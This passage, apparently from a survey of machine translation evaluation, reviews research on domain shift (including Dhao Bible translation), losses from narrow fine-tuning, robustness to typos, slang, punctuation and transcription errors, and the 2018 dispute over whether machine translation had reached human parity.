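Many languages have only one domain of text for training a translation system. For most languages, biblical text is often the only large digital resource. In August 2025, 2,574 languages had a complete New Testament, but only 776 had a complete Old Testament. In *Context Volume Drives Performance*, Setiawan, Merx and Lau (2026) studied one of these languages, Dhao, which fewer than 5,000 people in eastern Indonesia speak. They fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter model from the No Language Left Behind project on the Dhao New Testament (7,644 verses, with 5% held out) and tested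 it on the first 500 verses of Genesis.

In Genesis, 25.9% of the English words were missing from the training verses, compared with 8.1% in the held-out verses of the New Testament, even though many researchers would treat both texts as one domain, the Bible. The model scored 25.19 spBLEU on the held-out verses and 7.66 on Genesis (spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts subword pieces instead of words). Some of its errors closely resemble those of the older systems. Where Genesis 11:5 has "the Lord", the model wrote the Dhao for "King David", who appears often in the New Testament. Elsewhere it repeated one word over and over.

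Setiawan and colleagues then gave the model's drafts to a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to correct them where necessary. They varied the amount of Dhao material in the prompt, which came from the New Testament and from a published grammar that supplied 1,011 translated sentences and a dictionary of 2,377 entries.

| System | Test text | spBLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | New Testament | 25.19 | 36.17 |
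| Fine-tuned model | Genesis | 7.66 | 27.11 |
| Gemini alone, no examples | Genesis | 2.98 | 18.84 |
| Gemini correcting drafts, no examples | Genesis | 10.65 | 27.94 |
| with five fixed examples | Genesis | 12.54 | 29.62 |
| with the whole dictionary | Genesis | 16.27 | 31.32 |
| with retrieved sentences | Genesis | 18.93 | 35.28 |
| with the dictionary and retrieved sentences | Genesis | 19.88 | 35.21 |

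Gemini could barely translate into Dhao unaided, but it could recognise a repetition loop and cut it short. It corrected "King David" by comparing the draft with the English verse and with dictionary entries in the prompt. Most of the improvement came from retrieval, in which the system searches the available translations for sentences with words similar to those in the verse. The number of examples mattered more than the search method, which made little difference, and the best setting supplied about 137 sentences per verse.

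Nearly all of the useful sentences came from the New Testament. Removing the grammar's sentences from the search lowered the score by less than half a point, to 18.47. The fine-tuned model had therefore already trained on most of the material that Gemini used to correct it, so part of the original loss must have come from the model's inability to apply its training data to unfamiliar verses.

The complete system recovered about 70% of the fall in spBLEU and nearly 90% of the fall in chrF++, which also gives credit for partly correct words. These percentages are somewhat generous because the New Testament scores come from uncorrected drafts, which Gemini might also have improved. The study covers one language and one change of text, and relies on automatic metrics. For work with Bible corpora, the paper recommends holding out whole books instead of random verses, since a random split hides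 the fall in scores on unfamiliar text.

### What narrow tuning costs a language model

A large language model starts with much broader training than the specialised systems above, but developers then tune it on translations from particular domains.

*Salute the Classic* (2024) repeated Koehn and Knowles' grid with Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, fine-tuning a separate copy on each of the five domains. The copy tuned on law scored 62.0 BLEU on legal text, and the one tuned on the Koran scored up to 40 points less. Many of the errors were milder than in 2017. The copy tuned on IT translated the German word for foil packaging as "slide pack", and the copy tuned on medical text turned a crime scene into the scene of an accident. A larger version of Llama 2 scored higher overall but still had a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar domains. When tuned on all five domains together,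 this larger version matched or beat the single-domain copies on every domain except the Koran, where it scored 0.3 BLEU lower.

More recent work shows a smaller loss. *PAMT* compares systems on eight domains that its translation training covers, such as law, medicine and subtitles, and on five that it does not, such as e-commerce. Three of the systems are versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters.

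| System | Eight covered domains (BLEU) | Five other domains (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no translation tuning | 28.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PAMT training | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.3 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 31.2 |

The untuned model serves as a control. It scored 2 points higher on the five other domains than on the covered ones, so those texts are not harder for it. Ordinary fine-tuning on translated sentences then raised its score by 4.6 points on the covered domains and lowered it by 2.5 on the others. A developer who looked only at the covered domains would have chosen the fine-tuned model and given users with e-commerce text worse translations than before. The harm was modest, however, since COMET fell by less than one point out of 100 on the five other domains.

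PAMT training avoided the loss. The model writes out its reasoning before the translation, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good translations and for reasoning steps that make the reference translation more probable. Results from a second system by the same group suggest that reinforcement learning helps. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned the same Qwen model to imitate written examples of reasoning about translation. Its average quality score on unfamiliar domains, which combines BLEU with two neural metrics, fell slightly, from 64.7 to 64.1. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 66.3.

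This agrees with Wang and Sennrich's 2020 finding, since reinforcement learning, like minimum risk training, scores the model's own translations. It is weaker evidence about exposure bias, because the reinforcement stage used 20,000 additional training examples. Ye and colleagues' system still scored about a point below GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the unfamiliar domains.

How much general translation quality a model loses in fine-tuning depends on how well it already translates and how narrow the new data is. Ranathunga and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained translation model on progressively larger samples of a single domain and tested it on FLORES+. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 25,000 Bible verses lowered its score by 7.2 chrF++ points. The same increase in government text lowered it by 2.1 points, while news, subtitles and general web text did not lower it. A small language model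 that could hardly translate at first improved on FLORES+ whichever domain it trained on, because it had little translation ability to lose. Larger models also seem to lose less. After light fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter version of TranslateGemma, a language model specialised for translation, lost about 3 points on FLORES+, and the 12-billion-parameter version lost none.

A loss on specialist text can also go unnoticed while general quality improves. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the original LLaMA (2023) on more web translations kept raising its general translation quality, but very slightly lowered its scores on technical text when tested with example translations in the prompt. In one English–Russian test, fine-tuning on 18,000 examples lowered COMET from 0.831 to 0.823.

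### Is anything still out of domain?

Large commercial models are trained on much of the public web, which includes a great deal of law, medicine, scripture and film dialogue. One could reasonably object that such models have no unfamiliar domains left, and that experiments with single-domain systems are no longer relevant.

For widely used languages and common subjects, the objection is largely right. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had no difficulty with the five domains unfamiliar to the fine-tuned Qwen model. Careful fine-tuning can also carry over to new subjects. *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation* (2026) describes a system that picks out matching fragments in example translations before it translates. The system did about as well on software text from the GNOME project, a domain absent from its fine-tuning, as on the domains it had trained on. The newest general-purpose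 model compared above is GPT-5, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the remaining losses may now be smaller.

The objection is much weaker for languages with little text online. The web contains Genesis in a great many languages, but Gemini still could not translate it into Dhao. A model needs enough text in the language itself, preferably on the same subject. *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) gives a similar example for Bhili, a language of western India. A model fine-tuned on government text scored 60.1 chrF++ when translating such text from Bhili into Hindi, but 33.4 on school textbooks. Some of that drop may be because the textbooks are harder to translate, though models generally did better on a domain if they had trained on it.

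Terminology remains difficult even between major languages. *PAMT* reports experiments on a WMT test set in which each sentence contains a term with a prescribed translation. Given only the German source sentence, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each produced the prescribed English term about 38% of the time. Many of their other choices may have been acceptable synonyms rather than errors. But a manufacturer that always calls a part a "retaining ring" does not want "circlip" in its manual. A model cannot learn that preference from web text, so the manufacturer has to supply a glossary or examples.

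Such mistakes are as hard to notice as the older hallucinations because the sentence around them reads well. When the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 mark the errors in GPT-4o's German–English translations, about half concerned accuracy, 11% terminology, and only 7% fluency. A reader who checks a specialist translation without looking at the source would miss most of these errors.

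## Typos, slang and speech-recognition errors in the input

A benchmark can match a company's subject matter exactly and still differ from its text in form. Customers misspell words, leave out full stops, use slang or dictate into a phone. Researchers call these departures from standard writing noise. Neural systems of the late 2010s often failed completely on noisy text, and larger models have since recovered most of the translation quality lost to random typos. Progress is much harder to show for slang, missing punctuation and misheard speech.

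### How a typo reaches the model

Subword systems receive numbered tokens instead of letters, so a typo that a reader barely notices can replace one common token with several unrelated ones. Suppose byte pair encoding has learned the seven merges listed below. (The list is invented, and real ones contain tens of thousands.) The tokeniser applies them in turn to "because" and to the misspelling "becuase".

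| Merge | "because" | "becuase" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | b e c a u s e | b e c u a s e |
| b + e | be c a u s e | be c u a s e |
| a + s | no change | be c u as e |
| c + a | be ca u s e | no change |
| u + s | be ca us e | no change |
| us + e | be ca use | no change |
| ca + use | be cause | no change |
| be + cause | because | no change |

The correct word becomes a single token that appears in thousands of training sentences, while the misspelling is split into five tokens, two of which, "be" and "as", mostly occur in words unrelated to causes. The model can still recover the meaning from the surrounding words, but only if its training has prepared it for such sequences.

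### Scrambled letters and real misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three German–English systems on transcribed talks after damaging the German text. In one version they swapped two neighbouring letters inside every word of four letters or more. In another they replaced one letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard. For a third version they collected misspellings from Wikipedia revisions and from language learners, and inserted one wherever the collection had an entry for a word, which affected about 40% of the text. The systems received these BLEU scores:

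| System | Clean | Swapped letters | Wrong keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus (subwords) | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| char2char (single characters) | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| charCNN (words built from characters) | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |

Using characters instead of subwords helped only a little, because character-based networks also learned to rely on letter order. Few real texts have an error in every word, so the experiments with swapped letters and wrong keys are stress tests. Still, a German speaker easily translated a scrambled paragraph in which Nematus copied most of the words unchanged.

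Correcting the spelling before translation helped only partly. Google Translate scored 38.7 on the clean German text and 18.6 on the text with natural errors. Running Google's spell-checker and accepting its first suggestions raised the score on the text with errors to 25.0. In Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, correction lowered the score slightly.

Belinkov and Bisk also trained the charCNN system on damaged text. It learned to handle almost only the kind of damage it had seen. After training on wrong keys, it scored 33.3 on wrong keys but 13.9 on natural errors, about the same as without the extra training. Training on natural errors improved its handling of them but lowered its score on clean text by 9 points. Training on a mixture of fully scrambled words, wrong keys and natural errors gave scores between 29.8 and 31.6 on every version of the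 test. These scores somewhat overstate the system's robustness, because the natural errors for training and testing came from one collection and shared some misspellings.

Artificial errors prepared the system poorly for natural ones, perhaps because they included no phonetic misspellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and no missing letters. In a manual check of about 40 natural German errors, each of these types made up about a third.

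*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reported a better result from a different mixture of synthetic errors. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying intact and a 10% chance each of losing a letter, gaining one, having one replaced or having two swapped. On German text with natural errors in 39% of the words, this raised a Transformer's score from 12.5 to 23.3 BLEU, recovering about half of the loss caused by the errors. The score on clean text fell by less than a point. Deleted letters mattered most. Without them in the mixture the score was 15.0, whereas leaving out swaps made almost no difference. The same training recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech.

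### Comments from Reddit

Adding errors to transcribed talks does not make them resemble informal online writing, which differs in more than its errors. For a more realistic test, Michel and Neubig (2018) built *MTNT* from English, French and Japanese Reddit comments. They kept comments that looked unlike standard training text and paid professionals to translate them, which gave about 1,000 test sentences in each of four translation directions. Besides misspellings, their list of noise types includes spoken forms ("wanna"), abbreviations ("tbh" for "to be honest"), dialect, site jargon ("upvote"), emojis, masked swearing and words borrowed from another language mid-sentence.

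A system trained on parliamentary debates and news commentary scored 33.5 BLEU on English–French news and 21.8 on Reddit comments. Further training on about 36,000 other translated sentences from Reddit raised the second score to 29.7. Before that training, the system's French was too formal for the source, using "votre", the formal "your", too often and the familiar "tu" too rarely. Some errors remained after the extra training. For example, the French "je suis pas catho" ("I'm not Catholic") was translated as "I'm not catho!"

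The English comments had 2.2 spelling errors per hundred words, compared with 0.2 in the news. Even so, about 98 words in a hundred were spelt correctly, so misspellings could hardly account for a fall of nearly 12 points. Results from Karpukhin and colleagues' training method support this reading. The method worked well on misspellings but did not consistently improve translation of the Reddit comments, where the score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 in one direction and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other. Training on words with randomly dropped letters is unlikely to teach a system that "catho" is short for "catholique".

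### A slope for robustness

Peters and Martins (2025), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, repeated earlier typo experiments with larger models and found that typos harmed translation much less than before, even though the developers of the open models had not used any technique designed for noise. Researchers had for several years considered it settled that neural translation breaks on noisy input.

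Peters and Martins tested four systems: OPUS, a family of small models that each translate in one direction; NLLB, the 3.3-billion-parameter model from the No Language Left Behind project; Tower, a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took source sentences from the FLORES-200 devtest set and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the words by swapping two adjacent characters, deleting one, doubling one or replacing one with a character from a neighbouring key. They scored the output with COMET on a scale of 0 to 100, and gave the metric the clean source so that the typos would not directly affect the scoring.

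To express each system's decline as a single number, they fitted a straight line through its clean score:

COMET(p) ≈ COMET(0) + slope × p

Here p is the share of corrupted words, from 0 to 1. The line has no free intercept, so only the slope has to be estimated, and ordinary least squares gives

slope = Σ pᵢ × (COMET(pᵢ) − COMET(0)) / Σ pᵢ²

where the sums run over the noise levels tested. This number is the COMET-slope. It estimates how many points a system would lose if every word had an error, so a value closer to zero means a more robust system. For English to French, the results were as follows:

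| System | Clean COMET | Swap | Delete | Double | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| Tower | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

On clean text, OPUS and GPT-3.5 are 1.1 points apart, and a developer might well choose the small model because it is cheaper to run. Now suppose that one word in five has a swapped pair of letters:

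OPUS: 87.74 − 0.2 × 71.02 = 73.5

GPT-3.5: 88.83 − 0.2 × 4.46 = 87.9

The gap grows to 14.4 points. These figures are values on the fitted lines, not measured scores. The formula weights heavy corruption more than light corruption, so the line may fit less well at 20%. Even so, scores on the clean benchmark gave almost no indication of the difference.

The systems also failed in different ways. For French to English, NLLB and GPT-3.5 went on producing fluent English as the noise increased.

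### Size, languages and tokenisers

A comparison of two further models counts against both size and multilingual training as explanations for the improvement over OPUS, which is at least 14 times smaller than the other systems and the only one that is not multilingual. NLLB-1.3B and M2M-1.2B are multilingual translation models of nearly the same size. On English–French swaps, NLLB-1.3B lost about as little as the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model, while M2M-1.2B lost nearly as much as OPUS. Size may still contribute, since a 600-million-parameter NLLB model lost more than NLLB-1.3B but less than M2M-1.2B. Peters and Martins leave the cause open.

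The tokeniser does not explain the difference either. On clean English, OPUS used 1.25 tokens per word and GPT-3.5 used 1.24. With a wrong key in every word, the figures rose to 2.71 and 2.23. Both systems received badly broken words, yet the slope for this kind of noise was −73 for OPUS and −8 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 splits even correct Korean into small pieces, about four per word, so a typo leaves more of the sequence intact than it does for OPUS or NLLB. But GPT-3.5 degraded more on Korean source text than on any other language, with a slope of −20.89 for swaps when translating into English.

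Exposure to real typos during training may also make models more robust. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates typing slips on each language's keyboard. They compared its typos with random errors of the same four types, using a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma. At 70 typos per 100 words, the model scored 29.7 on FLORES-200 with the realistic typos and 24.2 with the random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training text contained similar slips. However, the two scores were practically equal at 10 typos per 100 words. At the higher rate, errors from Wikipedia's edit history lowered the score more than either kind, possibly because they also include wrongly chosen words.

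### What the slopes predict for real posts

Peters and Martins also tested the same systems on MTNT, a dataset of Reddit comments. From English to French, OPUS scored 77.5 COMET, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3. The systems that were most robust to artificial typos thus also did better on Reddit comments. Fine-tuning on comments raised OPUS to 79.4 and NLLB to 80.9.

Based on the slopes, two misspellings per hundred words should lower the score by roughly 1.5 points for OPUS and less than 0.2 for GPT-3.5. The actual scores were 10.2 and 7.5 points lower than on FLORES-200, respectively, so misspellings can explain almost none of the drop for GPT-3.5. Some of the drop for both systems may come from harder sentences or from different habits in the reference translations.

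A second experiment isolates the effect of non-standard spelling better. MultiLexNorm is a collection of social media posts, mostly tweets, each paired with a version that annotators rewrote in standard spelling. Between 7% and 9% of the words in the English, German and Spanish posts needed changing. The collection has no reference translations, so Peters and Martins used quality estimation (QE):

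ΔQE = QE(clean post, translation of clean post) − QE(clean post, translation of original post)

A value near zero means the original spelling did no harm. From English to German, the difference was 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also had the smallest difference in the other three directions tested. This comparison is close to the matched control for noise described earlier, but it uses a neural metric instead of human raters. Because the metric compares both translations with the standardised post, it might also penalise a translation for keeping the original's slang.

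Spelling correction, a partial remedy in 2017, became less useful as translation models improved. Peters and Martins tried JamSpell, a fast checker that looks at three words at a time, and a 1.2-billion-parameter language model they trained to correct errors. When at least half of the English words had artificial typos, the larger corrector raised OPUS's score by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 became slightly worse. On clean text, the larger corrector lowered scores by at most 0.11 points.

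On the Reddit comments, both correctors lowered every system's score by at least a point. With Tower as the translator, the larger corrector improved 29% of the translations and made 35% worse. The correctors were trained on other kinds of text, and the comments contained few true misspellings. Always choosing the best of the three translations (uncorrected, or after either corrector) would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 81.3 to 82.2. Correction therefore helps some sentences, but it is hard to predict which ones.

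Several generations of stronger systems have replaced all of these models. The GPT-3.5 version dates from November 2023, and Tower derives from Llama 2, a 2023 model.

### Typos after GPT-3.5

Results like these have encouraged the view that scale has solved the problem of noise, which is close to true for random typos in widely used languages. GPT-3.5 already lost less than a point when a fifth of the English words had swapped letters, and there is little reason to expect the much stronger models of 2026 to do worse.

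Smaller models, which people run on their own computers for privacy or to save money, are still sensitive to typos. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters on translation, reasoning and comprehension in 12 languages. With 10 typos per 100 words, the average score of the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell by 9.9% for the smallest, 5.7% for the middle one and 3.7% for the largest. The Qwen models showed no benefit from size, with falls of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. These are averages over all the tasks, so the loss in translation alone may be different. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised the models' scores but left the loss from typos about the same.

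The effect of typos also depends on the source language. In Zhao and colleagues' translation tests, typos did more harm when the Gemma models translated into English than when they translated from it. Peters and Martins earlier found the same pattern for Tower, whose slope for swaps was −27.64 from French to English and −18.70 in the other direction. Testing only with misspelt English may therefore overestimate how well a model handles typos in other languages.

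Users of language models can also make typos in the instruction. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, by adding errors to the instruction without changing the text to be translated. Misspelt instructions mainly led the models to add unwanted remarks or answer in the wrong language, and seldom damaged the translation itself. The choice of instruction affected the results more than most realistic errors did.

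### Spellings that carry tone

The best translation ignores typos because they are accidental, but writers choose informal forms such as "wanna" or "catho", and translating these as if they were the standard words loses some of the tone. Robustness therefore can't simply mean giving the same output for the original and the corrected text. A model that translates an angry, abbreviated post into a polite full sentence would do well by that definition but might misrepresent the writer.

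The system in Michel and Neubig's experiment had learned none of the casual words. Models trained on much of the web have learned far more slang, which probably explains part of their advantage on MTNT. They still have to choose a level of formality in the target language. Researchers also disagree about what a correct translation of slang looks like, which affects how they build and score test sets such as RoCS-MT.

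In *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Supryadi, Pan and Xiong (2024) labelled 1,001 Indonesian comments from Twitter with ten noise types and translated them into Chinese with four NLLB models. Non-standard grammar appeared in 647 of the comments, and spoken forms and slang were also common. One comment ends in "njir", an insult that compares people to dogs. BLEU was 11.4 for the smallest model and 14.0 for the largest, and human ratings also rose with model size. But they had no standardised version of the comments for comparison, so the larger models may simply have been better at Indonesian and Chinese. The reference translations also corrected the grammar and standardised the slang, so they are of limited use for judging tone.

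### A missing full stop

Changing punctuation alters a sentence less than any misspelling does, because every word stays intact. Jwalapuram (2023), in *Pulling Out All The Full Stops*, added or removed one punctuation mark at the end of German, Japanese and Ukrainian sentences and sent both versions to Google, DeepL and Microsoft in December 2022. Jwalapuram then removed any difference in the final mark between the two translations and counted them as inconsistent if the chrF score between them was below 75.

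Adding a full stop to Japanese sentences that lacked one made 24% of Google's translations inconsistent, 31% of DeepL's and 21% of Microsoft's. Yet average chrF against the reference translations changed by no more than 0.2 points, since some translations improved while others became worse. An average over a test set can therefore hide the fact that individual sentences are unstable. German was much steadier, at 0% to 8%. (Question marks had larger effects, but adding one can legitimately change a translation.)

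Leaving out the full stop sometimes changed the meaning of the translation. DeepL translated a Ukrainian sentence as "If ever you do not want to write to me" with a full stop and as "If you ever want to write to me again" without one. Microsoft's translation of another sentence changed from "we all have firearms here" to "we have all the firearms here" when the full stop was removed. More often the style changed. Sentences without a full stop tended to produce clipped translations like headlines, presumably because most such sentences in the systems' training data were headlines.

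A missing full stop may act as a false signal of domain. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) proposes a similar explanation for its results. Adding final punctuation raised chrF by 0.69 on average for translation into English, and every language pair benefited. Without it, a model translating into Kalaallisut, the language of Greenland, sometimes produced Danish.

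Shejole, Deoghare and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Assessing and Improving Punctuation Robustness in English-Marathi Machine Translation*, assembled 54 English sentences that become ambiguous without their internal punctuation. One is "Police say suspect confessed lawyer denies claim". IndicTrans2, a specialised model for Indian languages, translated this as the police saying that the suspect's lawyer had denied the claim, and left out the confession. With a comma after "confessed", it translated the sentence correctly.

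| System | Input | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2 | punctuation missing | 21.7 | 0.739 |
| IndicTrans2 | punctuation correct | 26.2 | 0.761 |
| IndicTrans2 | punctuation restored by a second model | 25.1 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5-mini | punctuation missing | 18.7 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | punctuation missing | 23.4 | 0.759 |

Shejole and colleagues conclude that large language models are less robust to missing punctuation than methods built for the task. The scores support this only weakly. GPT-5-mini's low scores may reflect weaker Marathi rather than difficulty with missing punctuation, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has nearly the same COMET score as IndicTrans2 on correct input. With 54 sentences, small differences could also be due to chance. The clearest evidence comes from IndicTrans2 alone. Missing punctuation lowered its score by 4.5 BLEU, and a separate restoration step recovered most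 of that loss.

### When the transcript is wrong

Speech-recognition errors differ from typos because a recogniser outputs words from a vocabulary, so its mistakes are usually correctly spelt words that fit the sentence. If a nurse says "Give her fifteen milligrams" and the transcript reads "Give her fifty milligrams", the translator receives a clear instruction with the wrong number, and nothing in the text looks wrong. A typo such as "fiftene" would have alerted a reader and left most of the word in place.

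A larger translation model can't solve this in general. If two different utterances produce the same transcript, a system that receives only the transcript can't tell them apart, so at least one translation will be wrong. Information from outside the sentence sometimes helps. An earlier mention of the dose might expose the error, or medical knowledge might show that fifty milligrams is implausible for that drug. Otherwise, the system needs the recording, or at least the recogniser's list of alternatives.

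Many recognition errors are less severe. A wrong homophone, such as "their" for "there", leaves enough evidence for a good model to work out the intended word, and a transcript without punctuation raises the same problems as the police headline. Results on transcribed speech, which WMT's General task now includes, reflect all of these problems as well as the looser grammar of conversation.

Raters can miss the errors as well. A rater who compares the translation with the faulty transcript will find "fifty" in both and mark the sentence correct. To detect the mistake, the rater needs the recording or a transcript that a person has checked against it.

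## Meaning that depends on other sentences

A rater can often spot a wrong pronoun or name by reading just the neighbouring sentences, but sentence-level evaluation leaves them out. Experiments with professional translators in 2018 contradicted the assumption that a document's quality is the sum of its sentences' quality. Language models have since become good at choosing the translation that fits the context from a set of options, but there is less evidence on how reliably they produce such a translation themselves.

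### What a lone sentence hides

Languages differ in what a speaker has to state, and an earlier sentence often supplies what a later one leaves out. The table gives an example of each of five common problems. The pronoun and connective examples come from Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, and the other three come from *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019), a study of English–Russian film subtitles.

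| What depends on context | Source | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | You took the statue out? No, it wasn't there. | German "er" (masculine) for "it", although "die Statue" is feminine |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | You saw what happened. We all did. | Russian for "We all wanted" instead of "We all saw" |
| Formality | We haven't really spoken much since your return. Tell me… | Formal Russian "you" in one sentence, informal in the next |
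| Names and terms | Not for Julia. Julia has a taste for taunting her victims. | Two Russian names, Dzhuliya and Yuliya, for one woman |
| Discourse links | La liberté ne se décrète pas. Or, la construction communautaire… | "In fact" for the French "or", where the writer is objecting and means "But" |

In each case the second sentence is acceptable on its own. For the ellipsis and the connective, the missing information is in the source text. For the name, the formality and the pronoun, it is partly in the translation. French has two words for "river", the feminine "rivière" and the masculine "fleuve", and a later pronoun has to agree with whichever one the translator chose. A system therefore needs its own earlier output as well as the earlier source sentences. (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026), in *MetaDocEval*, plant errors of this kind on purpose to test automatic metrics.)

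Voita and colleagues measured how often translations that are acceptable alone are wrong together. They translated 2,000 pairs of consecutive subtitles with a system that handled each sentence separately, and annotators judged the translations first alone and then together. In 11% of the pairs, at least one translation was bad by itself. In another 7%, both were good alone but wrong together, so a sentence-level evaluation would have missed about 40% of the faulty pairs. The 7% figure is conservative because annotators had to accept a pair if any wider context could have justified it.

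Ellipsis caused 29% of the hidden errors, inconsistent formality about a quarter, and inconsistent names and wording 14%. Pronouns that refer back to a noun, the problem researchers have studied most, caused only 6%. The proportions would differ in other languages and genres. An engineer's report, for example, rarely addresses anyone as "you" but repeats many technical terms.

### Two wrong sentences in forty

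Even a low error rate per sentence affects most long documents. Suppose a system gets 5% of sentences wrong because it lacks context, and suppose the errors are independent. The chance that a document of n sentences has at least one is

P(at least one error) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For forty sentences this is 1 − 0.129, or about 87%. Yet the average document contains only two such errors. If raters read the whole text and deduct 20 points out of 100 for each wrong sentence, the average sentence score falls by one point, and it doesn't fall at all if they see each sentence alone.

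| Sentences wrong for lack of context | Forty-sentence documents with an error | Fall in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 1 point |
| 1% | 33% | 0.2 points |
| 0.25% | 10% | 0.05 points |

For nine in ten documents to be free of these errors, a system can make at most about one error per 400 sentences. A sentence-level benchmark of ordinary size could not reliably detect the difference in average score between that system and one that makes four times as many errors.

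Real errors are not independent, since a system that gives the pump the wrong gender may do so every time the pump comes up. If errors always came in runs of four, the same 5% error rate would affect about 40% of documents instead of 87%, with more errors in each affected document. Errors also differ in severity. A German reader will probably work out what a wrong "es" refers to, but "We all wanted" changes what the speaker claims.

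Adding context can also leave metric scores almost unchanged. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt trained an English–German system on passages of several sentences and tested it on WMT news. It scored 62.2 on an early version of COMET when it translated each sentence alone and 62.1 when it had the preceding text. Either few sentences in that news depended on context, or the metric could not detect the effect of context on those that did.

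### The human-parity dispute

In March 2018, a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human ratings of the machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one source sentence and one translation at a time and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The best version of the system averaged 69.0, a newly commissioned human translation 68.5, and WMT's human reference translation 62.1.

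The team repeated the evaluation on several samples, mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters, and limited its claim to this language pair and to news. But its definition counts failing to find a difference as parity, so an evaluation that is less sensitive to errors makes parity easier to reach. The system also translated every sentence in isolation, and the raters had no way to see any errors this caused.

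Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, compared the same two translations again, with different raters and a different method. They asked professional translators with an average of nearly 14 years' experience which translation was better. Four saw the Chinese source and judged adequacy, while others saw only the English and judged fluency. Each group judged both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

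| Quality judged | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | sentence | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | document | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | document | 22% | 29% | 50% |

For single sentences, the difference in adequacy was not significant (p = 0.244), even though professionals compared the translations directly. The machine translation had a slight lead, but for whole articles the raters significantly preferred the human translation (p < 0.05). The greater amount of text in a document doesn't explain this reversal, because adding up small differences that don't depend on context should have widened the machine's lead.

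One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of those sentences has no reason to suspect that the others name the app differently.

The experiment was small, with 200 judgements of adequacy for documents, and raters often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters also preferred the human translations for fluency even when they judged sentences without context.

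Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found further problems with the original evaluation. Two professional translators and three researchers without translation training ranked the Microsoft, Google and human translations. They worked through 49 documents in order, with the previous and next sentences in view. A rating system then converted their rankings into scores.

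Half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and this half had a less varied vocabulary. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher than the machine translation, at 1.94 to 1.20. On text originally written in English, the machine scored 1.06 and the human 0.77, a difference that was not significant. Toral and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings. The human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on original Chinese, a borderline result (p = 0.06), and had no lead on the rest.

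The raters' expertise also affected the results. On the original Chinese text, the professionals scored the human translation at 2.25 and the machine translation at 1.20. The untrained raters scored them at 1.32 and 0.94, a difference that was not significant, and agreed with one another about half as much as the professionals did. Some of the human translations were also poor, with phrases such as "Take a look of the astounding architecture". Toral and colleagues suspected that these were the work of inexperienced translators or lightly corrected machine output. A system that ties with such translations is not necessarily as good as a skilled professional.

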